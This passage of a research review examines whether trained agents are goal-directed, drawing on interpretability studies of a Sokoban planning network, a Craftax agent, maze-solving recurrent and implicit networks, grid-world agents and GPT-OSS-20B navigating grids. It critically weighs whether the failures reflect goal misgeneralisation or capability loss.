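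Walls produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few squares, so that another branch can replace it. The researchers traced this in a 20-by-20 level, where the branch growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative values weakened that branch, and a different one connected with the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall, as the plan made with the faulty map did in the pocket example.

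They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in the channels for the next few moves. The researchers expect a lower figure for the short-term channels because negative values there also help determine which direction is chosen.

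It is less clear whether this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The 2025 paper describes the strength of a route's activations as something like a value, though it doesn't measure the route's length. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

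Although training penalised every step, the agent normally takes short routes because they connect sooner. It therefore uses "the route that connects first" as a proxy for "the shortest route", and the two were the same except when the researchers wrote the half-built routes into the network's memory. It matters more for explaining why agents fail that the network builds a whole route and revises it at obstacles, which a rule such as "reduce the distance to the goal" doesn't do.

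### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. A probe has a list of weights w for each answer, and adding w to the activations g at a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when the routes were for the agent, and 80.6% when they were for a box. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

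The agent had to fill in the rest of the long route, which suggests that it formed a new plan. But these levels had only one alternative route, so once the edit had ruled out the short one, the agent had little left to work out.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, on standard levels that a greedy player can't solve. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's output to a chosen level α:

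h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights. If the output h·p is already at least α, nothing changes. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the agent's own direction had much less effect (7.1%, or 20.7% by the more generous count).

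When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. This is close to evidence that the agent had a goal, which the CoinRun results did not provide.

### Time before the first move

The agent solves more levels if it has to stand still at first, because each of these "thinking steps" gives the network three more ticks. With six thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 6.9% of medium-difficulty levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. In levels that it could solve only with thinking steps, the agent had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without them.

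Bush and colleagues designed levels to bring out this mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and found that longer corridors required more thinking steps.

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
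|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The decoded plans help explain the greedy push. The agent's planned route grows backward from the far end of the corridor, and nothing in the plan conflicts with that push until the route reaches the corridor's entrance. The agent's behavior is better explained as planning that sometimes has to give way to a move before the plan is ready than as a fixed rule, "push the nearest box onto the nearest target". The agent's path alone fits that rule, but a rule that depends only on the current picture would choose the same move after three extra steps on the same picture, and the agent's choice changes.

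The agent also seems to have learned to gain time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these circles. They also trained versions of the agent that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions waited in place of many of the circles. Circling can therefore be part of working out a route, even though it looks like confusion.

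### Levels that are too large

The last part of the network accepts only grids of the size used in training, 10 by 10 squares including the outer walls. To test the agent on larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with small probes that read the next move from the last layer. On ordinary medium-difficulty levels, the probes chose the same move as the original part 77.9% of the time. They then tested the agent on levels from public collections.

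| Level size | Levels tested | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 squares in either dimension | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| More than 10 in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| More than 10 in both | 484 | 64 (13%) |

Size alone matters less than these figures suggest, because the sets of levels also differ in difficulty. The agent did best on a set made for children, in which no level had both dimensions above 10, and failed every level in some sets that the researchers themselves found hard to solve. The substitute output may also have caused some failures at every size.

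A second test varied only the size of the level. The researchers built levels in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a zigzag of vertical lanes. The agent solved every version up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the route.

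This is partial directional behaviour that a simple distance rule doesn't explain. The lanes force a box to travel up and down on its way to the right, so an agent that accepted only moves towards the target should also get stuck in the small versions, which this agent solved completely.

The 2025 paper traced the failure to the path channels, where activations fade as a route grows. In a level of 40 by 40 squares, the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training had only made the filters strong enough for small levels. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, without further training, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the level with the misleading branch at up to 40 by 40, after previously failing it at 30 by 30.

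A made-up example shows why a small change in the weights can matter. Suppose the signal for a route keeps 80% of its strength with each square. It has 11% left after 10 squares and almost nothing after 40. If we multiply the weights by 1.2, the signal keeps 96% per square, which leaves 66% after 10 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 would make the signal grow by 12% per square, so even the signal for a wrong route would not fade.

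The real network limits how large its activations can get, but the researchers found that larger factors could still leave the plan stuck on a wrong route, with chaotic activations elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about the best factor. According to the main text, the network solved a 40-by-40 level with a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

The zigzag failure is the clearest case of capability loss so far. The agent's plans still led towards the right targets, and strengthening the process that extends them was enough for the agent to complete the route. The substitute output can't explain the failure, since the agent used the same kind of output before and after the change. But the researchers report this repair for only two level patterns, so the same problem may not explain most of the failures in the public collections.

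The agent can also fail in levels of the normal size. In one, it puts a box on a target, takes it off, puts a second box there, and repeats this indefinitely. Each push is competent, and an observer might conclude that the agent's goal is to swap boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this failure to a known weakness of planners that handle each part of a problem separately, and report that it happens rarely.

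### Looking for goals in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game, similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Training rewards a series of increasingly complex achievements, so the agent has many possible goals at any moment, whereas in Sokoban the goal is always to get boxes onto targets. *Searching for Goals*, an undated blog post, reports an attempt to find such goals in an agent and change them. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps, that chooses each move from a record of recent observations.

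The first probes were trained to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing. They were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. If a hungry player is standing next to a cow, a probe can predict "hunt the cow" without any information about the agent's goals. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network represents a goal, because the probe may have inferred the goal from information about the scene in the network's activations.

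The researchers then added the probes' weights to the activations, much as Bush and colleagues had done, but this didn't make the agent pursue other goals. They conclude that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, which is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. If the raw observation already predicts the goal almost perfectly, the activations can't predict it much better, even if they do contain a goal. A fairer test would use situations that look the same but where the agent then acts differently, perhaps because of what happened earlier.

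The failed steering is also inconclusive, because a probe can rely on the wrong activations. In Sokoban, changing the agent's planned direction through a probe worked 20.7% of the time at best, while editing the corresponding channels directly worked 53.2% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that their earlier probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Probes are even more likely to learn features of the scene in Craftax, because the scene alone predicts the goal so well.

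### Transplanting weights

The second approach changed the agent's weights. The researchers made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained copy at the new task. The researchers used this method to make the agent hunt cows, make torches or build bridges across water.

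These tasks are useful in the normal game, and the extra training was a twentieth of the original, so by Shah and colleagues' retraining test, the agent probably already had most of the skills. The small number of changed weights is less informative than it seems, because the penalty encouraged the training to leave most weights nearly unchanged.

*Searching for Goals* offers two explanations of the result. The transplanted weights might evaluate each action by how well it serves a goal, in which case the researchers had changed how much that goal counts. Or they might simply strengthen reflexes, such as "when there is coal nearby, mine it". The researchers think the second is more likely and compare these reflexes to the shards of shard theory. They say the agent has reflexes linked to particular goals, which can be at least partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected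 to a new goal. They found different sets of "goal weights" for different tasks, rather than one common set that could be adjusted to specify any goal.

They call the weight results inconclusive because both readings predict that the agent will kill more cows after the transplant. The conclusion about long-range reasoning is also weaker than the one for Sokoban, because Bush and colleagues searched for planned moves on each square, while the Craftax study searched for goals. An agent could plan a route to a cow without storing "cow" as a separate goal that a probe can find. Nobody has reported looking for such routes in the Craftax agent.

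### When the usual route is blocked

As with the CoinRun agent, blocking the usual route should distinguish a planner, which looks for a detour, from an agent with good reflexes. The latter should react to the obstacle if it learned how to in training, and otherwise keep trying the same route or wander until something triggers another reflex. The table shows which of these predictions researchers have tested.

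| Kind of agent | Prediction when the route is blocked | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, short detour | Forms a new route before reaching the obstacle | Yes, in five Sokoban examples |
| Planner, detour beyond its range | Covers part of the way and stops; a stronger plan signal helps | Partly, in long Sokoban levels but not with a newly added wall |
| Reflexes, familiar obstacle | Uses a learned reaction, such as building a bridge over water | Not in Craftax |
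| Reflexes, unfamiliar obstacle | Gets stuck, or gets past by chance | Not in Craftax |

In five Sokoban examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step, across the agent's planned route for a box. In all five, the decoded plan changed over the next few steps to a route around the wall. One new route went right, down, left and then up to a target that had been straight below the box. The evidence is qualitative, and the researchers give no success rate over a larger set of levels.

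Bush and colleagues also removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent's plan changed in three of five examples, and the agent kept to the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. An agent that ignores a shortcut can therefore still be a planner, so adding a wall is a better test of planning than removing one.

The same test would help to interpret the Craftax transplants. Researchers could put a cow behind an obstacle that the agent can't cross or dig through, with the whole detour in view, and see whether the cow-hunting agent heads for the opening or the cow. An agent that headed for the cow and got stuck might lack a suitable reflex, or it might still be a planner with a short range, like the Sokoban agent in the zigzag. Varying the length of the detour would distinguish these explanations, because a short-range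 planner should fail only on long detours, while an agent with no suitable reflex should have trouble even with short ones.

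## Maze-solving networks given altered mazes

The Sokoban network had the right targets but failed when the level grew too large for its plans. Networks that only solve mazes show such failures more clearly, because researchers can alter the maze in several ways without changing the task. Each network receives a picture of a maze with the start and end marked in colour and produces a black-and-white picture with the route in white. It learns from mazes paired with their correct routes, without reward or trial and error.

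Unlike agents, these networks output a whole route at once instead of moving through the maze, so they can't get stuck behind a wall or react to one. An agent that takes a wrong turn also has to choose its next move from a new place, whereas a wrong pixel can leave the rest of a network's route intact. The results are therefore good evidence about finding routes but much weaker evidence about how an agent pursues a target over time. The advantage is that a wrong answer is hard to attribute to a wrong goal, because the start and end vary between mazes and a network that ignored their marks would rarely draw the right route.

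### More computation for larger mazes

An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, and each convolutional layer carries information only a short distance across the picture. A recurrent network can reuse one block of layers, so researchers can run the block more times on a larger maze without retraining. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained such a network on mazes of 9 by 9 squares, with at most 30 passes through the block. The squares include the walls, so each maze has 5 by 5 positions joined by passages.

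Two changes to earlier designs let the network handle much larger mazes. It receives the original picture again at every pass, so it doesn't lose information about the maze during a long computation. In part of the training, the researchers first ran the block a random number of times, then trained the network to finish the solution from there. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular pass, for example the fifth. With both changes, the network solved 97% of mazes of 59 by 59 squares. It solved 83% without the change to training and failed at this size without the repeated picture.

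At 201 by 201 squares, the network solved 74 of 100 mazes. Of the 26 it failed, 20 answers had a single wrong pixel and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start after the network had found the route, and the network corrected its answer within a few passes. The marked end therefore still influences the answer late in the computation, although in this test the network only had to erase the last stretch of its route.

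Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, used an implicit network, which iterates until its internal state settles. For a maze x, it looks for a state z that the block f leaves unchanged:

z = f(x, z).

The final layers then turn z into a picture of the route. Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it ends in the same way from any initial state. Similarly, if we repeatedly add 1 to a number and halve the result, we approach 1 whatever number we start from, but if we only add 1, we never settle. The researchers found that path-independent networks made better use of extra iterations. To encourage path independence, they started half of the training examples from random states and varied the number of iterations.

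A network can solve a maze without settling on a single internal state. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that the recurrent network usually ends up alternating between two states, even when it has solved the maze. The implicit network always settled in their tests, but it got some of the largest mazes wrong.

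### Filling dead ends

The Alignment Forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* proposes an explanation of what the recurrent network computes. It comes from 2023 work at the research organisation FAR AI that later led to the Sokoban studies. The author trained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9-by-9 mazes, ran it on a 33-by-33 maze and plotted its output over 40 passes. In the author's interpretation, the network marks dead ends as not part of the route and spreads that mark back to the nearest junction, where the spreading stops until all but one of the branches have been decided.

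*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes dead-end filling, a known maze algorithm that, at each step, discards every position with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the end. An invented maze with nine positions shows how it works. The lines are open passages, A is the start and I is the end.

```
A---B---C
    |   |
D   E   F
|   |
G---H---I
```

D and F each have one neighbour, so the first round removes them. That leaves G and C with one neighbour each, and the second round removes those. A and I also have only one neighbour, but the rule exempts them. The remaining positions, A, B, E, H and I, are the route.

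The table shows what happens if we open a passage between E and F, or keep the original maze and move the start to B.

| Maze | First round removes | Second round removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D, F | C, G | A, B, E, H, I: the route |
| Passage opened between E and F | D | G | A, B, C, E, F, H, I: the route and a loop |
| Start moved to B | A, D, F | C, G | B, E, H, I: the route |

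The new passage creates a loop through B, C, F and E. Every position in the loop keeps at least two neighbours, so the algorithm can't remove any of them. It never measures length, so it can't compare the two ways round. It doesn't need to in a maze without loops, because there is only one route.

Even in mazes with loops, dead-end filling never deletes part of the shortest route. Each position on the route between the start and the end has two neighbours that are also on the route, so none can be the first to become a dead end. The algorithm fails by leaving extra paths open, such as a loop far from the route and the corridor that leads to it.

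### Three ways to alter a maze

Knutson and colleagues tested the best recurrent network from Bansal and colleagues and the best implicit network from Anil and colleagues on altered mazes. In earlier tests, the mazes had differed from the training mazes only in being larger. All the mazes in training and in those tests had no loops and started at a dead end.

The researchers varied the maze size from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99 squares, with 100 mazes at each size. They then allowed the start to have several open neighbours. To add loops, they generated a loop-free maze and opened each wall with a fixed probability. They counted a network's answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid route.

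| Change | Recurrent network | Implicit network | Do more iterations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze | 100% at every size, given 3,000 iterations | Nearly 100% on smaller mazes, lower above 59 by 59 | Yes |
| Start with several neighbours, 9 by 9 | 72%, down from 100% | 94%, down from 100% | No |
| Loops | Falls steeply as soon as loops appear | Almost the same pattern | No, beyond 30 iterations |

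The recurrent network could solve a maze about 120 times the area of the mazes it was trained on, but it failed on more than a quarter of the small mazes when the start was no longer at a dead end. Running it for longer makes up for extra distance but doesn't help with the other two changes.

The implicit network's result on large mazes also depends on the numerical routine that searches for the settled state. One setting limits how much information the routine can store from earlier iterations. At 40, which appears to have been the original value, the network failed on every 49-by-49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000 and got much better results from the same weights. Like the Sokoban repair, this is good evidence of capability loss, because the network had learned enough to solve those mazes but the procedure that ran it prevented it from doing so. Memory requirements limited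 how far the researchers could raise the setting, so the remaining failures above 59 by 59 may have the same cause.

### How close the network is to the algorithm

If the recurrent network fills dead ends, it should produce the same output as the algorithm, including the same mistakes. The researchers ran both on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The network's output matched the algorithm's in 98.8% of them, including cases where both were wrong. The shared mistakes are more informative than the shared successes, because any successful method draws the same route in a loop-free maze, but there is no reason to expect most other methods to leave exactly the same loops in the picture.

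The implicit network matched the algorithm much less often. Its answers usually looked similar to the algorithm's, but some stretches of white were missing in large mazes or mazes with many loops. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it has also learned something like dead-end filling, though less successfully. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on how the pictures look, not on exact matches.

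Dead-end filling solves a loop-free maze wherever the start is, as in the last row of the nine-position example, but both networks fail on some loop-free mazes when the start isn't at a dead end. The 98.8% agreement with the algorithm was measured on more than a hundred thousand mazes that all start at a dead end, so we can't use it to predict what the network will do when the start is somewhere else.

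Accuracy fell as the number of open neighbours at the start increased, but it stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew. If every extra square of the route added a risk of error, the networks should have failed more often on larger mazes, so the constant rate suggests that the errors begin near the start. In training, the start always had exactly one opening, so the networks may have learned to recognise a start partly by that pattern. This is only a guess, since the researchers found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they didn't.

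### What the wrong routes look like

The networks often get most of the route right. In mazes with loops, when the recurrent network's output matches the algorithm's, it contains the whole shortest route plus extra squares. The implicit network's output can also have gaps in the route. When the start has several neighbours, many mistakes are in the start square or right beside it. Some answers are wrong by one or two pixels, while others lack large parts of the route.

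The accuracy score counts all of these as complete failures, along with any usable route that is too long. In one maze with loops, a simpler implicit network that the researchers themselves trained drew a valid route of length 11, while the shortest had length 8.

An agent that followed these pictures could do much better or worse than the score implies. If a picture had an extra loop, the agent could still reach the end if it could choose between paths at the junctions. But a gap of a few pixels in an otherwise perfect route could leave it stranded. If the gap were near the end, the agent's path would look like partial directional behaviour, even though the picture was wrong from the start.

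Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may explain the failures in mazes with loops. There is a case for this, because the recurrent network almost perfectly finds everything that is not a dead end, which is a proxy for the shortest route that fails when a maze has loops. By Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, the network could therefore count as competent at the wrong task.

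But the network still connects the marked start to the marked end, and it doesn't favour some other place. It is simpler to say it uses a method that assumes there are no loops. This is close to heuristic navigation, since the method repeatedly applies a local rule, although here the rule finds complete routes whenever the maze has no loops. Goal misgeneralisation can't explain the failures at the start in the same way, because removing dead ends would still give the correct route there, and a network that competently pursued this proxy would have succeeded. Capability loss explains those failures best.

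### Adding loops to the training mazes

To see whether training could fix the problem with loops, the researchers trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes in which they opened each wall with a set probability. A probability of 1% was enough to raise accuracy sharply across their test mazes, especially for the recurrent network. Even at 1%, about 15% of the training mazes contain at least one loop, because a loop-free 9-by-9 maze has 16 walls between neighbouring positions and opening any of them creates a loop.

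Networks trained on mazes with more loops did better overall but worse on mazes larger than those in training. The recurrent network trained only on loop-free mazes solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Part of the decline may come from how the mazes were built, because larger mazes have more walls to open and therefore more loops. At the same 1% rate, a 29-by-29 maze has about two extra openings on average, compared with 0.16 in a 9-by-9 maze.

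In *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, a thesis on the same experiments, Knutson (2025) takes the jump in accuracy as a sign that the network switched to a different algorithm. But in the joint paper, the researchers could not identify an algorithm that matched the new networks' answers, and they doubt that the networks behave algorithmically at all. A network can improve on a wide range of mazes without having learned a general method.

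"Out of distribution" therefore covers several kinds of change, and an agent can keep a skill under one and lose it under another. To claim that an agent has kept its skill in a new environment, researchers have to test that skill under the same kind of change. This complicates the blocked-route test for a goal. The Maze agent could take a detour only if researchers added loops, which its training mazes did not have. If it then failed, the cause might be the unfamiliar loops rather than the lack of a goal. Training it on mazes with loops first, or checking that it can reach cheese in its usual place when there are loops, would help distinguish these explanations.

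### Failure on a familiar grid

An agent can also miss a clearly specified goal when its environment has not changed. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents on small grids and tested each on its training grid. The main experiments used an open 8-by-8 grid. The network received the coordinates of the agent and the goal, and estimated the value of moving to each neighbouring square. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

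Dash trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds and tested each on every combination of start and goal. On average, the agents reached the goal 44% of the time, and individual networks ranged from 26% to 67%. The tests allowed 16 steps, and no two squares on the grid are more than 14 steps apart, so an agent that always reduced its grid distance to the goal would have succeeded every time. The agents that failed had not reliably learned even this heuristic.

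In the tests, the agents always took the move with the highest estimated value and had no memory. For a given goal, each square therefore leads to exactly one next square. Every path must end at the goal, at another square where the agent stays put, or in a repeating cycle. Dash traced all these paths. For about half of the combinations of network and goal, at least half of the squares led to the same wrong end point. For about a third, at least three-quarters of the squares led to the goal.

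Moving the goal to a diagonally adjacent cell can greatly change the paths an agent takes under the same network. One network sent the agent to the goal at (3,4) from every start, but when the goal was at (4,3), most starts led into a cycle in the upper part of the grid. Someone who saw only the second case might conclude that the agent preferred the upper part. The first case counts against a fixed preference, because the agent also went to the goal from starts in that area.

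Dash also counted how many of the squares next to a goal lead directly onto it. An agent has to enter the goal from one of these squares, so if none lead onto it, the agent can never reach it from elsewhere. Agents reached the goal from 9.5% of starts on average when at most half of the neighbouring squares led onto it, and from 91.5% when all of them did. An agent can therefore come right up to its goal and move away because one estimate is slightly too low. Good moves near the goal are still not enough, because the agent may get caught in a cycle before it gets there.

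These failures fit capability loss better than goal misgeneralisation, although "loss" is slightly misleading because the agents had never mastered the task. Each network trained on only 500 attempts, while the grid has 4,032 combinations of start and goal, so most never occurred as the beginning of an attempt. Success also fell with distance, as it does with grid size for the language model discussed next. A researcher who sees an agent move in a sensible direction but stop short in a new environment should check how often it does the same in its training environment. If it already stops short there, the change of environment may have little to do with the failure.

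## A language model agent in grid worlds

Dash could compare each agent's failures with its behaviour in training because the agents were trained and tested on the same grid. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison for a language model, because developers rarely publish the text that makes up most of its training data. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in grid worlds. Its training data may have included thousands of similar mazes or none. The experiments vary the difficulty of the task, but it's unclear whether a failure in a large grid is a failure out of distribution.

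This agent also differs in receiving its goal as an instruction. The prompt defines the symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, and includes an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It then shows the whole grid, with each square written as one token, the unit in which a language model reads text. The model reasons in words, answers with up, down, left or right, and receives the updated grid. The prompt doesn't list earlier moves, so an agent that has just backed out of a dead end has no record of having been there.

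The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from 0 (completely open) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each combination, the researchers generated 10 grids and ran the agent 10 times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route. This limit cut off runs in which the agent moved back and forth between the same squares. The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

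### How walls affect accuracy

The main measure is the share of optimal moves, those on a shortest route to the goal. It fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops. In such a maze, only one of the four moves is ever optimal, so an agent moving at random would score about 25%. The share also fell as the distance to the goal grew, up to about 20 steps. Once the researchers took size and density into account, distance mattered mainly in grids of 13 by 13 and 15 by 15.

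The figure for open grids is an average over all five sizes, so the agent made practically no mistakes even in the largest open grid. It therefore made more mistakes in larger grids only when there were walls. Open grids of the same size can differ only in where the agent and the goal are, so the agent must have been following the goal, unlike the CoinRun agent, which ran to the right regardless of where the coin was.

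But an agent that simply reduced its grid distance to the goal would also make no mistakes in an open grid and do worse as walls were added. Arghal and colleagues compare the model with an optimal policy, not a distance rule, so the fall in accuracy is as consistent with heuristic navigation as with planning that contains errors.

Because of the step limit, an agent with a moderate error rate can move towards the goal but stop before reaching it. In a maze without loops, every move takes the agent one step closer to the goal, one step further away or into a wall. Suppose that two-thirds of its moves are right, as in the densest grids, and that the errors are spread evenly. If every error is a step back, the agent gets one step closer for every three moves and has covered about half the route when it reaches the limit, even though it has the right target and chooses the right move most of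 the time. If every error is a bump into a wall, it just about reaches the goal.

### Mirrored and rotated grids

The researchers checked for a bias towards certain layouts by reflecting each grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (swapping rows and columns) or exchanging the start and the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult. None of them made a statistically significant difference to any measure over 300 pairs of grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of a grid.

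The test is weaker than it appears because it measures whether scores shift in one direction across all the pairs. If the agent were better at going right than left, and starts and goals were spread evenly over the grids, reflection would make about half of the grids easier and the other half harder, so the average would stay the same. A more informative test would check whether the agent's score differs more between a grid and its mirror image than between two sets of runs on the same grid. The perfect score in open grids is better evidence against a fixed direction.

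### A key that opens nothing

Three further tests added a key. In the first, the agent had to fetch the key to unlock a door that blocked the way to the goal. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. In the example grid in the prompt, the agent has to walk past the door to reach the key and then come back, so an agent that only reduced its distance to the goal would stop in front of the door. The model can therefore switch to a temporary target, although the prompt includes the information that keys unlock doors and an instruction to get the key first.

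In the second test, the researchers removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those took it towards the key. Some would have done so by accident, since roughly half of all possible steps in an open area bring the agent closer to any given square. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key delayed it but didn't replace its target. The Heist agent, by contrast, sometimes spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach pictures of keys it already had.

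The third test offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and in 75.5% of runs on the same grids without it. With about 100 runs in each condition, the difference is only about four runs and could easily be chance. The 67.3% pickup rate is more convincing, but it should be compared with how often the agent takes the same route without the key, because it may have preferred that side anyway.

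Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, since collecting keys is common in games. If so, the key is a proxy. The prompt could also be responsible, because it describes what keys are for even when the grid has no door. A reader who has just learned about keys and doors might reasonably fetch a key in case it is needed. Replacing the key with an unexplained symbol, or removing the passage about doors, would help distinguish the two explanations.

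### Decoding the model's map

A model can make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly, so the researchers tried to decode that representation from the model's activations. They recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model begins to reason, mainly from layer 15, in the middle of the network. They trained a probe that takes these activations and the coordinates of one square, and classifies the square as wall, open, agent, goal or outside the grid. Running the probe on every square produces a decoded map of the grid.

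A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly at every grid size. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, did much worse, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the network stores the grid in a non-linear form. This doesn't follow, because the linear probe could hardly have succeeded however the network stored the grid. It adds one term from the activations to another from the square's coordinates, and the activation term is the same for every square in a grid. The probe therefore has almost no way to place the goal on the left in one grid and on the right in another.

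The table combines figures from the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues. For the exact positions, the researchers took the square that the probe rated most likely to contain the goal or the agent.

| Grid size | Goal on the exact square | Agent on the exact square | Share of walls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 9 × 9 | 52% | 45% | 71% |
| 11 × 11 | 37% | 42% | 68% |
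| 13 × 13 | 40% | 27% | 69% |
| 15 × 15 | 20% | 40% | 67% |

The probe usually labels the true goal square as a goal, but it also labels nearby squares, so the decoded map shows only roughly where the goal is. In the largest grids, it finds 87% of goals, but only 7% of the squares it labels as goals are correct, so it labels about 12 squares per grid. The labelled squares are on average 2.3 steps from the real goal in the largest grids and 0.8 steps in the smallest.

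The probe misses about a third of the walls in all but the smallest grids. If the count includes the outer wall, which is always in the same place for a given grid size, the probe must do even worse on the inner walls that determine the route.

After the model has reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy in reading the map falls from 75% to 60%, and the share of goals it finds falls from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations have shifted from describing the grid to supporting the next move.

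### Moves that would be right on the decoded map

To test whether the agent was acting sensibly on a faulty map, the researchers computed the shortest routes on each decoded map. They then took every move that was wrong in the real grid and checked whether it would have been optimal on the map:

recovery = (moves wrong on the true grid but optimal on the decoded map) / (all moves wrong on the true grid).

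Suppose the agent is at row 3, column 3 of an open area, with rows numbered from the top, and the goal is at row 3, column 6. Only "right" is optimal, but the agent goes down. If the decoded map puts the goal one square too low, in row 4, going down is optimal on that map and the error counts as recovered. If the map puts the goal one square too high, the error doesn't count as recovered.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Recovery |
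|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains a substantial fraction of the failures, particularly in grids that have few walls or are small to medium in size. The table supports the claim about walls, but the claim about size is harder to reconcile with their results, since recovery was lowest in the two smallest grid sizes (48.3% and 42.4%) and highest at 11 by 11 (74.2%).

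Recovery rates were highest where there were the fewest errors. At a density of 0.2, 5.5% of moves were wrong, compared with 33.4% at a density of 1. If every density contributed the same number of moves, more than two-fifths of all errors would come from the mazes without loops, and the recovery rate over all errors would be about one half.

At every density except 0.4, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map at least as well. The open grids are the clearest case because the decoded map can only be wrong there about the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent made no mistakes on these grids, but 5.4% of its moves would have been mistakes on the decoded map, so it must have had better information about those positions than the probe recovered.

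A language model doesn't need to store the whole grid in three tokens, because at every layer it can attend to the grid's own tokens, and it continues to do so while it reasons. The blur may therefore come from what the network copies to those three tokens, or from the probe, rather than from what the agent "believes".

Arghal and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to reducing each blur to a single most likely square. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves. But this would have happened whatever the agent was doing, since each extra candidate can only add to the moves that count as optimal. The researchers themselves call a similar method rather loose.

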